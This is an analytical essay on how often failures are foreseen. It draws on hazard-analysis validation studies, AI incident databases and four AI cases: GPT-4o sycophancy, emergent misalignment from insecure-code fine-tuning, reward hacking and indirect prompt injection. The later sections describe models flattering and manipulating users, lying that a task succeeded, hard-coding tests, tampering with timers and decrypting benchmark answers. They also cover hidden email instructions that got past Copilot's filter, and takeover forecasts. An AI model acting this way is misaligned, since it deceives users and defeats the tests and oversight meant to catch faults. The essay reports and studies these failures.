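Every case so far began with a failure or an alleged one, and people then searched the files for warnings. Such a search can show that somebody foresaw a particular failure, but not what share of failures people foresee. To measure that share, researchers need a list of failures, or of possible failures, and a separate list of what analysts identified. They have compared such lists for chemical plants, military equipment, a clinic and data-processing software, and more recently for AI.

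### Hazard lists checked against accidents

Engineers who design a chemical plant usually carry out a hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways the plant could cause harm. In one common method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team asks what would happen in each section of pipe if there were too much flow, too little or none.

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, evaluated HAZOP and three other methods using descriptions of 51 accidents and disturbances at seven Finnish process plants and another 18 from a data bank. They judged which of the factors behind these events the methods would have identified if engineers had applied them to the whole plant.

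Suokas and Pyy put the share of failures that the methods could identify at about 55%. The share was 66% for physical equipment, 49% for human actions and 33% for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and wrong diagnoses of the plant's state were the hardest to find. Suokas and Pyy also expected the methods to cover management problems mostly in general terms, identifying the type of problem rather than the specific failure. In the air crashes, too, technical faults were foreseen more often than crews' responses.

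The 55% refers to contributing factors, not whole accidents. Suppose that an accident needs three factors and that analysts have a 55% chance of finding each, independently of the others. They find all three with a probability of

0.55³ ≈ 17%

and at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.45³ ≈ 91%

So they would rarely predict the full path to the accident, but they would usually find something whose removal would have prevented it. They might not remove it, though, as happened with the faulty speed probes on Air France 447.

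Nobody had run the four methods on these plants before the accidents. Suokas and Pyy made their judgements knowing what had happened, so hindsight bias probably raised the 55% figure.

### Two teams and one system

Accident reports also leave out hazards that have not yet caused an accident. Caseley, Guerra and Froome, in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, estimated how many hazards analysts had missed by comparing two lists for the same project. Two companies were competing to supply Britain's Ministry of Defence with equipment for a land vehicle. Both worked from the same requirements and safety standard, and spent almost the same time on early safety work, 344 and 350 hours.

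The estimate uses capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals. A biologist catches N1 fish in a lake, tags them and puts them back. Later the biologist catches N2 fish and finds that N12 of them have tags. If every fish is equally likely to turn up in the second catch, the tagged share of that catch should match the tagged share of the lake:

N12 / N2 = N1 / N

which gives a total of

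N = N1 × N2 / N12

Here the hazards are the fish and the two companies' lists are the catches. Midway through the assessment, one company had listed 46 hazards and the other 40, with 22 in common. Together they had found 46 + 40 − 22 = 64. The formula gives

46 × 40 / 22 ≈ 84

so about 20 hazards were on neither list, and each company had found only about half of the total. Some omissions were surprisingly ordinary. One company had missed excessive vibration, and the other had missed inadequate ventilation.

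By the end, the companies had listed 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common. They had found 46 between them, and the estimate was

40 × 41 / 35 ≈ 47

Each company had apparently found more than 85% of the hazards, and only about one remained unfound. Part of the improvement came from the task getting smaller, because the midway lists covered optional features that the project later dropped. Without those features, the midway estimate falls to about 68 hazards, of which the companies had found 56. Different auditors also made the two comparisons, and matching hazards takes judgement. For example, one company listed "human error" where the other listed inadequate training, poor manuals and a stressful working environment.

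The formula assumes that the lists are independent, so that a hazard on one list is no more likely than any other hazard to be on the second. This fails if some hazards are easier to find. Take a system with 100 hazards, half of them easy and half hard:

| | Hazards | Chance that a given team finds each one | Found by each team | Found by both teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 90% | 45 | 40.5 |
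| Hard | 50 | 10% | 5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 100 | | 50 | 41 |

The two teams have each found 50 hazards, 41 of which are on both lists. That makes 59 different hazards, and the formula puts the total at 50 × 50 / 41 ≈ 61. The teams would conclude that they had missed two hazards, when they had actually missed 41. The defence companies' final lists could overlap because they were nearly complete, or because both companies had found the same easy hazards. Knight and Leveson's separately written programs similarly failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict.

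The estimate can also be too high, because the two companies proposed different designs. A hazard that exists in only one design cannot appear on both lists, and the smaller overlap raises the estimate.

Caseley and colleagues then compared the two companies' severity ratings for the 35 shared hazards. The companies gave the same rating to 23. Their ratings differed by one step on seven hazards, by two steps on three, and by three steps on two, which one company considered negligible and the other catastrophic. Some of these differences arose because the companies' designs differed, with one using more toxic materials. But even one step can matter a great deal, as it did when Boeing rated an MCAS fault "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic".

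### Two workshops at one clinic

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar comparison at a north London service whose pharmacists monitor patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups used different methods of hazard analysis in separate workshops on the same day, one lasting two hours and the other six. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, and both worked through the same diagram of the clinic's tasks.

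| | Two-hour workshop | Six-hour workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 61 | 72 |
| Matched by the other workshop | 17 | 16 |
| Partly matched | 11 | 14 |
| Not matched | 33 | 42 |

The longer workshop gave 12 of its risks the highest rating and marked them for further analysis. The shorter one fully matched none of these and missed seven altogether, including the risk of losing track of patients who did not attend. Counting partial matches as half, Potts and colleagues estimated that 190 risks might exist, of which the workshops had found about 110.

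Even the estimate of 190 is probably too low. Earlier investigations had found that some of the most serious problems arose when patients moved between the clinic and other services, such as their family doctors. Both workshops largely missed these problems because the diagram covered only steps that the clinic controlled. Neither workshop mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the clinic takes blood samples. Because both groups concentrated on the same areas, their findings could not show how many problems lay elsewhere.

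The groups were small and new to these methods, and had less time than the methods usually take. The workshops also differed in method, length and membership, so the study cannot show which difference mattered most. But a change of people alone is evidently enough to produce a different list. In an earlier experiment by Shebl and others, which Potts and colleagues cite, two groups applied the same method to the same hospital process and had only a few risks in common.

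### Software failures that simple tests would have exposed

After software fails, researchers can check whether an ordinary test would have exposed the fault in the code. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) did this in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* for five widely used programs that store or process data across many computers. They studied a random sample of 198 serious failures that users had reported. They called 48 of these catastrophic because all or most users lost access or data.

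In 44 of the 48, the program had detected a minor error, such as a lost connection, and its own code for handling the error had turned it into a disaster:

| Cause of the catastrophic failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Error handler ignored the error, was unfinished or shut everything down needlessly | 35% |
| Error handler was wrong in a way that running it once would have revealed | 23% |
| Complex fault in the error handler | 34% |
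| Other causes | 8% |

Simple tests or code reviews would have caught the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures. In one case, a programmer had left an error handler containing little more than the note "TODO". When the rare error occurred, it brought down a cluster of 4,000 machines.

These failures were foreseeable, because the developers could have run every error handler at least once beforehand, without having to guess which error would happen. But the study does not show that anyone foresaw the failures. In all but one case, the developers had expected the error and written code to catch it, but had not realised that this code would fail. The closest thing to a warning was the "TODO" note, which marked the handler as unfinished but did not describe what would happen as a result.

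Yuan and colleagues also found that short automated tests could reproduce 77% of all 198 failures. This is weaker evidence that the failures were foreseeable, because whoever writes such a test already knows what went wrong. Most of the failures needed two or more events, usually in a particular order, and a tester working beforehand would have had to choose from an enormous number of sequences. The designers of the A330's flight-control software faced the same difficulty with the pattern of false readings that led to the Qantas flight 72 accident.

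The researchers then built a program to search code for the three most basic mistakes. In nine systems it flagged 121 new bugs and 379 examples of bad practice, and developers fixed or confirmed 143 of these 500. This counts as foresight because the program found specific faults in specific systems before those faults had caused a known failure. It is unclear how many of the faults would ever have caused a failure.

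### Applying these results to deployed algorithms

None of these percentages applies directly to trading algorithms, pricing models or recommenders. The 55% comes from Finnish process plants, and the 58% comes from a sample of failures only, which excludes the error handlers that worked.

The reasons the lists were incomplete carry over better. A competent team misses hazards that another competent team finds, and any team misses hazards outside the boundary it sets for its analysis. Knight Capital's staff reviewed their existing trading controls and never considered what a broken router might do. Zillow's published check on its offers covered only the homes it had failed to buy. A second team might have helped in both cases, but only if it could set its own boundary.

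Capture-recapture is less suited to deployed algorithms because it assumes that the population stays the same between samples. An algorithm can acquire new hazards whenever programmers change it or people react to it. Knight's programmers disabled the counter in Power Peg in 2005, so two complete lists of the router's faults from 2004 would have matched without including this one. Publishers began to favour divisive posts after Facebook changed its ranking weights. A hazard analysis before release can try to predict such changes, but it cannot find them by inspecting the system as it stands.

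### What AI incident databases count

The two best-known databases of AI failures after release are the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the first, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (events that could have led to harm) in the second. Both rely heavily on news reports. The OECD monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so an article that appears months later can add a second entry for the same event. Neither database records how many systems ran without trouble, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

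Incident databases are also poor at showing how often failures repeat. The AI Incident Database has a category for repeats, the "variant", which *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) defines as an event with similar causes, harms and system features to an earlier incident. That study covers 815 incidents but does not calculate what share are repeats. Such databases hold mostly high-level information (*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025), so two crashes by self-driving cars may look like repeats even if one car misread a lane marking and the other braked too late.

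*Compound AI System Reliability* (2026), a more detailed collection, sorts 150 incidents with documented causes into 23 types. All the incidents occurred in systems that combine several AI components. Endless retries and similar deadlocks account for nine incidents (6%), so some kinds of failure recur. But the researchers drew up the types after reading the incidents, so the types were bound to fit well. A more informative test would be to sort the next 150 incidents into the same types and count how many fit none.

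Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, call an unforeseen failure "negligent" if somebody could reasonably have foreseen it and "accidental" if nobody could have. They admit the labels are partly subjective. They class Amazon's sexist recruitment software as accidental, even though Yampolskiy and Spellchecker had predicted in 2016, before the case became public, that software for screening employees would be biased. The scheme has no label for a failure that somebody foresaw and others let happen, which is what the record shows for the Ethiopian Airlines crash.

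### Dated company disclosures compared with AI incidents

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available count of AI failures that were foreseen. Companies that file reports with the SEC must disclose risks that matter to investors. The study sorted both the disclosures and AI incidents since 2016 into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or false information. For 1,901 incidents, the data showed whether a company responsible for the system had disclosed that type of risk beforehand.

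The company involved had disclosed the risk beforehand for 852 incidents, or 45%. For another 99, it first disclosed the risk in its next filing after the incident, and for 950, or 50%, it had still not disclosed the risk by then. The share disclosed beforehand was 62% for system failures, which include malfunctions, false output and security attacks, and 1% for harms to society, such as damage to the news media or the concentration of power. Tesla had disclosed the risk type beforehand for 93% of its incidents, largely because it had warned of accidents involving its driver-assistance features. Meta had done so for 41%.

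At best, these disclosures predicted the kind of incident. A company that discloses more types of risk will match more incidents by chance, and nearly half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. To account for chance, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year and matched them again. By chance alone, the disclosures would have covered 54% of the system failures and 29% of the harms to society. The companies did slightly better than chance on system failures and far worse on harms to society.

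The shuffled total was also 45%, but the shuffle cannot be used to test whether the original 45% is better than luck. Most of a company's incidents in a given year fall under the same filing, so swapping their labels barely changes the number of matches.

The share of incidents whose risk type companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. This may only mean that companies now list more risks. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that companies' cybersecurity warnings became less closely linked to later breaches after the SEC's 2011 guidance led companies to disclose such risks whether or not they were exposed. Their own study starts from incidents, so it does not count false alarms. Since companies write these filings for investors, staff may also have known about risks that the filings leave out.

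### Developers' lists and AI-assisted forecasts

Developers often publish a "model card", a document that describes a model and its limits. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined about 460,000 cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Only 14% had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact duplicates. The paper also compared the risks on the cards with 869 incidents. Malicious use made up 22% of the incidents but only 4% of the risks that developers mentioned. Limited capabilities and other system failures made up 24% of the incidents and 37% of the risks.

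This comparison measures developers' emphasis more than their foresight, because the cards and incidents mostly concern different systems and many of the incidents happened before the cards were written. The largest gap between the cards and the incidents was also in deliberate misuse, such as fraud with fake videos, rather than in the systems' own failures.

Tests can also leave out whole classes of failure. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 public reports about AI agents, programs that act through other software. In 92 of them the agent failed without any attacker, as when a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database. The researchers compared these reports with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests, and found that every test involved an attacker. InjecAgent's makers designed it to test attacks, so this is not a flaw,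 but a developer who relied on it alone would miss the other failures. The researchers work for a company that sells security products for agents.

Scientists have also written many predictions with known dates about their own work. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) describes how NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required every paper in 2020 to include a statement on its possible effects on society, including harmful ones. Nobody seems to have checked those statements against what happened later.

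Researchers have tried using language models to predict harms. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) tested models trained on news coverage of AI's harms and rated their predictions for qualities such as relevance and plausibility, but a prediction can score well on both and never come true. Results also vary between models, much as they did between the clinic's workshops. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), models from five companies carried out the same kind of hazard analysis on three hardware systems, and the most thorough model was more than three times as thorough as the least.

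*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a newer tool that searches 2,034 past incidents for those most relevant to a new product. A language model rated the tool's choices above those of a simpler method in 86% of comparisons, and in 85% for products from a later twenty-month period. But the model rated only relevance, not whether the products later failed in those ways. The researchers already have the data for a more direct test. They could have the tool predict failures for the 9,688 products they collected up to October 2024, using only incidents from before then, and count how many of the predictions had come true by June 2026. Most of those products have probably had no recorded incident, so the test would also show how often the tool raises a false alarm.

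## Whether the failures of general-purpose models were foreseen

Nobody has counted predictions against outcomes for general-purpose models, so the evidence still comes from individual cases. For four of them, enough dated documents exist to judge whether the failure was foreseen: a ChatGPT update that flattered its users, an experiment in which training on bad code turned a model malicious, models that cheat on tests, and assistants that follow instructions hidden in the material they read. All four are famous, and writers on AI safety had discussed three of these kinds of failure for years. Less famous failures might have been foreseen less often.

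### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version praised almost anything, and told one user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. It also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw it, and the rollback began the next day.

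Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, and it follows from how companies train chatbots. Once a model has learned to write, its makers score its answers to questions and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The scores depend heavily on which answers people like. Approval is therefore a proxy objective, much as comments and reactions were at Facebook.

Ajeya Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021) predicted "sycophant" models that would pursue only human approval. Cotra imagined a financial adviser model that puts its customers into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4. In one test, they asked a factual question and then told the assistant that they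 doubted its answer. Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

They also analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. They published their tests 18 months before the update.

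The link between approval and flattery is looser than this suggests. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers more strongly to score well on a model of human preferences, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, and that the difference was often clearest where agreement was appropriate. Someone who knew the research in early 2025 could have predicted pressure towards flattery, but not how strong it would be.

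The closest prediction came five months before the update. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, noted that companies were increasingly interested in training chatbots on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They tried this with simulated users, and within a few rounds of training, a chatbot that had started out safe was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. It also learned to lie that it had booked a ticket when the booking tool had failed. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them and behaved well with everyone else.

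According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a reward of this kind and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This is the kind of unplanned interaction Perrow described, although it amplified an effect researchers already knew about.

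Before the release, OpenAI's automated test results generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares them with the rest, and those users liked it. Some expert testers who talked to the model said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the model based on the A/B test. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

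*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a less favorable account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and three employees said that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI maintains that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. If the employees are right, people at OpenAI named both the system and the fault in dated messages, and so foresaw the failure in the instance. Until someone publishes those messages, "foreseen in mechanism" is the safer grade.

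The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault. It measured approval and product use, and training had just rewarded the model for approval, so flattery would improve the result. Facebook's managers made a similar mistake when they judged fixes to the feed by the same flawed measure they were trying to fix.

Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) whether a proper sycophancy test would have helped. Williams and colleagues give some reason to doubt it, because their manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than before on existing sycophancy tests. The April model's flattery was much cruder, though. Ordinary users noticed it almost at once, and a tester who had shown the model a few terrible business plans would probably have noticed it too, so even someone who had read none of the research could have foreseen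 the failure.

### Bad code and malicious advice

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, a paper about fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The model learned to write insecure code, as they had expected, but it also gave malicious answers on subjects unrelated to code. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), its answers included a wish for AI to enslave humans, and advice to a user fed up with their husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze.

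The model gave malicious answers 20% of the time on one set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) explain in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley's team picked the eight questions in the first set afterwards, because they showed interesting behaviour, but fixed the 48 in the larger set in advance. The lower figure is therefore the better estimate. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never gave such answers.

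*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear in two control experiments. In one, the researchers trained the model on secure code, and in the other, on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The effect apparently depended on the model giving insecure code to someone who had not asked for it.

Betley called the finding totally accidental. Before the news got out, his team measured how surprising it was, which accident investigators can rarely do. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, they asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results were. The researchers rated the actual results "highly surprising", particularly the mentions of Hitler and the statements against humans. These ratings are better evidence that experts did not expect the result than a lack of earlier warnings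 would be, though they are not probabilities.

Researchers knew that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety training, as Qi and colleagues had shown more than a year earlier. At most, this means they foresaw the general kind of failure. A model with weakened safety training should agree to more harmful requests, but Betley's model refused many of those and gave harmful advice to people who had not asked for it.

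Later papers have argued that the effect is predictable. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each test question lay from the average of the training examples in a model's internal representation before fine-tuning. Questions farther from that average got less malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and maliciousness across 12 combinations of model and training data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict its scores afterwards.

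These methods predict which questions a model will answer badly if training damages it, but they would not have given anyone in 2024 a reason to expect damage. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early avoided the problem and kept at least 90% of the coding skill. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the effect is an avoidable by-product of training too long. But they found the stopping point by testing the models on 240 prompts about matters such as deception and violence, which the developer of a coding model had little reason to do before 2025.

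Still, asking a fine-tuned model a few unrelated questions takes little effort and would have exposed the fault without any theory of its cause. The failure was foreseeable by the standard applied to Knight Capital's router, even though almost nobody foresaw it. It was also found in a laboratory, in a model that nobody had released to the public. But OpenAI was selling fine-tuning to customers, any of whom might have unknowingly used flawed examples.

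Once researchers knew where to look, they found the effect in many places. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, reports producing it with bad advice about health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and reversing it with 200 good examples. This fits Downer's idea of an epistemic accident, because engineers had reasonably assumed that narrow training has narrow effects, and every model trained on that assumption could fail in the same unexpected way.

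### Cheating on tests

If a program scores a model's work, the model can raise its score by doing better work or by exploiting the program. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues called the second option reward hacking in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). One of their examples was a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess, and so disables its camera. Cotra wrote in 2021 that powerful models might easily game any test humans could design. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, predicted a more advanced form in which the model understands its situation and uses that knowledge to exploit the reward.

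Released models have since behaved in these ways:

- In February 2025 Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the model sometimes wrote code that handled only the test cases, so that it passed the tests without solving the problem.
- In June 2025 the evaluation group METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of tasks and 8 of 1,087 at another. In one task it was supposed to speed up a program, and it tampered with the timer.
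- In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, while taking a test of web research called BrowseComp, had worked out which test it was taking, then found and decrypted the answers.

The last example comes closest to what Ngo, Chan and Mindermann had in mind, although it is debatable whether finding the answers online counts as cheating when the test is of finding answers online. METR's figures are the most useful. It found cheating rates of 30% on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another, and explained that in the first set the model could see all of the code that scored it. Amodei and colleagues had described this mechanism almost nine years earlier. An obvious precaution against it is to prevent the model from accessing the scoring code. None of the early papers estimated how often models would cheat.

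In early 2025, no one could have said how widely reward hacking would damage a model's behavior. Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks and saw more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no general malice. Li and colleagues cite later work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which reward hacking did lead to broad misalignment.

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2016 paper and a pioneer of training models on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. The examples above support both concerns, but they provide little evidence about the further steps from gaming a grade to taking control, which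 nobody has observed.

Christiano's forecast has a deadline, unlike most warnings about AI, but it cannot be tested until a takeover happens or November 2029 passes without one. Even then, the result may not show whether the forecast was accurate, because he gave the probability as "high" rather than as a number. If he means 30%, he considers three years without a takeover the most likely outcome.

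### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model reads the user's request and any web page or email it consults as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts are commands. Someone who writes the page or email can therefore include instructions that the model may follow. The programmer Simon Willison named this problem "prompt injection" in September 2022, after Riley Goodside had shown that a few words of input could make a model abandon its original instructions. In February 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described a more dangerous, indirect version in *Not what you've signed up for*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an assistant later fetches for another user. They showed that this worked on Microsoft's Bing chatbot and warned that attackers could use it to steal data.

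In June 2025, 28 months later, the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's emails and files. An outsider could email an employee hidden instructions, and Copilot could then leak internal data without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

The definition of failure used for the other cases excludes hacking, so strictly it excludes this kind of attack. The attack is included here because the weakness is in how the model processes text, and because the model's makers knew about it. Microsoft had installed a filter to catch such messages, but Aim's email got past it. Yuan and colleagues had found much the same with error-handling code. Greshake and colleagues foresaw the mechanism, but this did not lead to a reliable defence, because nobody knew how to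 make a model read a document while ignoring the instructions in it.

### From single-task systems to general ones

| Failure | Best earlier prediction | Grade | How long before |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT flatters its users | Williams and colleagues | In mechanism; perhaps in the instance, by OpenAI's testers | 5 months |
| Training on bad code makes a model malicious | Qi and colleagues | In kind at most | More than a year |
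| Models cheat on tests | Amodei and colleagues | In mechanism | Almost 9 years |
| Assistants obey hidden instructions | Greshake and colleagues | In mechanism | 28 months |

These grades are about as good as those for trading algorithms and pricing models. That is awkward for a common argument about general-purpose AI, which runs as follows:

1. A single-task system has a bounded job, so its makers have the best possible chance of listing its failures.
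2. Its makers were often surprised all the same.
3. A general-purpose model has many more uses, and so many more ways to fail.
4. Its makers will therefore be surprised more often.

The first premise is weaker than it looks, because a system with a bounded job can still face unbounded conditions, as the Patriot case showed. The second premise is true of the makers, but in many cases somebody inside or outside the company had described the mechanism. It also rests on famous failures, which are a biased sample.

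The third premise conflates uses with causes. One flaw in training can affect thousands of uses. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants deferred to the user's opinion on mathematics, poems and arguments, and Cotra could predict sycophancy without knowing what people would use chatbots for. The number of causes may therefore grow much more slowly than the number of uses. But the shared mechanisms that allow one explanation to cover many uses also allow a fault in one use to spread to others. In Betley's experiment, a fault spread from computer code to marital advice, which surprised the experts.

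The conclusion follows from weaker assumptions than its supporters usually claim. Suppose that analysts find 60% of the hazards in any system. They would miss 20 of the 50 hazards in a single-task system and 2,000 of the 5,000 in a general-purpose model, a hundred times as many, without being any worse at prediction. The argument is therefore sound as a claim about the *number* of surprises, provided the third premise holds at least roughly. But the four cases give no reason to think that a larger *share* of a general-purpose model's failures will be surprises.

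People who find the argument too gloomy reply that someone usually knew beforehand, so the fault lies in ignoring warnings. OpenAI's update supports this reply, because the research was public and the testers were uneasy, but the company released the update anyway. Copilot's flaw supports it less, because Microsoft had acted on the warning. Emergent misalignment does not support it, because there was no specific warning to ignore.

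Listening to warnings is also harder than the reply implies. In the essay that predicted sycophantic models, Cotra also described a biotechnology model that secretly releases pathogens so that it can quickly develop the cures. Nobody has reported anything like that. The essay gave no odds for either prediction, so a manager who read it in 2021 had no way of knowing which one to prepare for first.

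Unlike a single-task system, a general model has no fixed task against which to list hazards. This difference bears on both sides of the dispute and is the basis of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's contrast with the toaster. Sara Hooker, who leads a research lab at the AI company Cohere, told Quanta Magazine that the creator of a large model has "only seen a fraction of possible uses". OpenAI reported after the April update that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier.

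Someone had identified this hazard in advance. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, grew alarmed that vulnerable people were confiding in chatbots built on the company's models. She tested how the technology handled questions about suicide and eating disorders, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff debated the matter in memos and on Slack. Krueger now says that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She could identify the hazard even though the models had no fixed task, but the lack of one made it harder to know how widespread this use would become, and so how much attention it deserved.

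The second difference is that wide use can expose a fault quickly. If a fault appears once in a million conversations, a company that tries 10,000 before release has about a 1% chance of seeing it. If 500 million people each have one conversation in the first week after release, the fault appears about 500 times. The flaw behind Qantas 72, by contrast, took more than a decade to surface. Software on a company's own servers is also quick to repair. OpenAI's rollback took about a day, while the 737 MAX was grounded for well over a year.

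But somebody has to recognise the fault when it appears. Flattery was obvious to the person receiving it, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It went back to a version from March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged was also sycophantic. That version stayed in use through the spring and summer. Since March, Altman had been receiving emails from people who believed that ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that *The New York Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died.

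Some of those people might have become ill anyway, and the cases don't show how common the problem is. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. In a trial with 10,000 users, the same percentage is seven people. A company that measures only user satisfaction will not find them, and some of them may be very satisfied. Wide use therefore leads companies to correct faults that annoy users much faster than faults that users enjoy or cannot see, such as vulnerability to hidden instructions in an email.

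### What the law counts as foreseeable

By late November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. Foreseeability matters in such cases because courts generally do not hold people liable in negligence for harm that no reasonable person would have expected. Courts usually ask whether the *type* of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone predicted the exact sequence of events. This test is close to foresight in kind, so a loose reading of it would make nearly every AI failure foreseeable.

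Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that the ordinary version of the test fails for a different reason. It relies on common sense about how people behave, but AI systems sound human while often behaving in ways no human would, so users cannot be expected to foresee the harm. Developers could foresee much of it through testing, but they have little incentive to test because what they learn may later count against them in court. Rane cites a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot as an example of blaming the user. Tesla argued that the driver should have been paying attention, but the jury was not persuaded. Boeing had similarly relied on its pilots.

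Rane proposes that responsibility should depend on what each party knew about the system and how diligently it tried to find out. Regulators would require developers to test their systems and publish the results. Courts would presume that AI is less predictable than a person, and developers could rebut the presumptions against them with evidence such as independent tests on a representative sample of actual uses. Developers would then no longer benefit from avoiding knowledge of how their systems behave. The weak point is the representative sample, because the maker of a general-purpose model cannot draw one before release, when the uses do not yet exist. A continuing duty to test the model on new uses as they appear would make more sense.

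In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Kolt (2023) assumes that the largest harms from AI will be hard to predict and easy to explain afterwards. He wants regulators to prepare for surprises by anticipating a wide range of risks, trying out different rules and revising them as they learn. Yet one of his examples is research on sycophancy, which shows that more powerful models tend to reinforce their users' preferences. He wrote this 18 months before the sycophantic GPT-4o update, so a lawyer for an injured user could cite the article as evidence that the harm was predictable.

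Under Rane's standard, OpenAI would have trouble defending the April update, because tests for sycophancy were public and it had not made them part of its release process. Emergent misalignment is a better test of the standard, because a company's defense would depend on the date. If a company had fine-tuned a chatbot on flawed code in January 2025, safety researchers could have testified that they would not have expected it to recommend poisoning anyone. If the company had done so a few months later, it would have had to explain why it had not first checked for such behavior by asking the chatbot a few questions.

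## Methods for predicting a general model's failures before release

Testers need only a few questions to find a common fault. The model that Betley's team trained on insecure code gave malicious answers 5.9% of the time on their larger set of questions, so 50 such questions would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one malicious answer.

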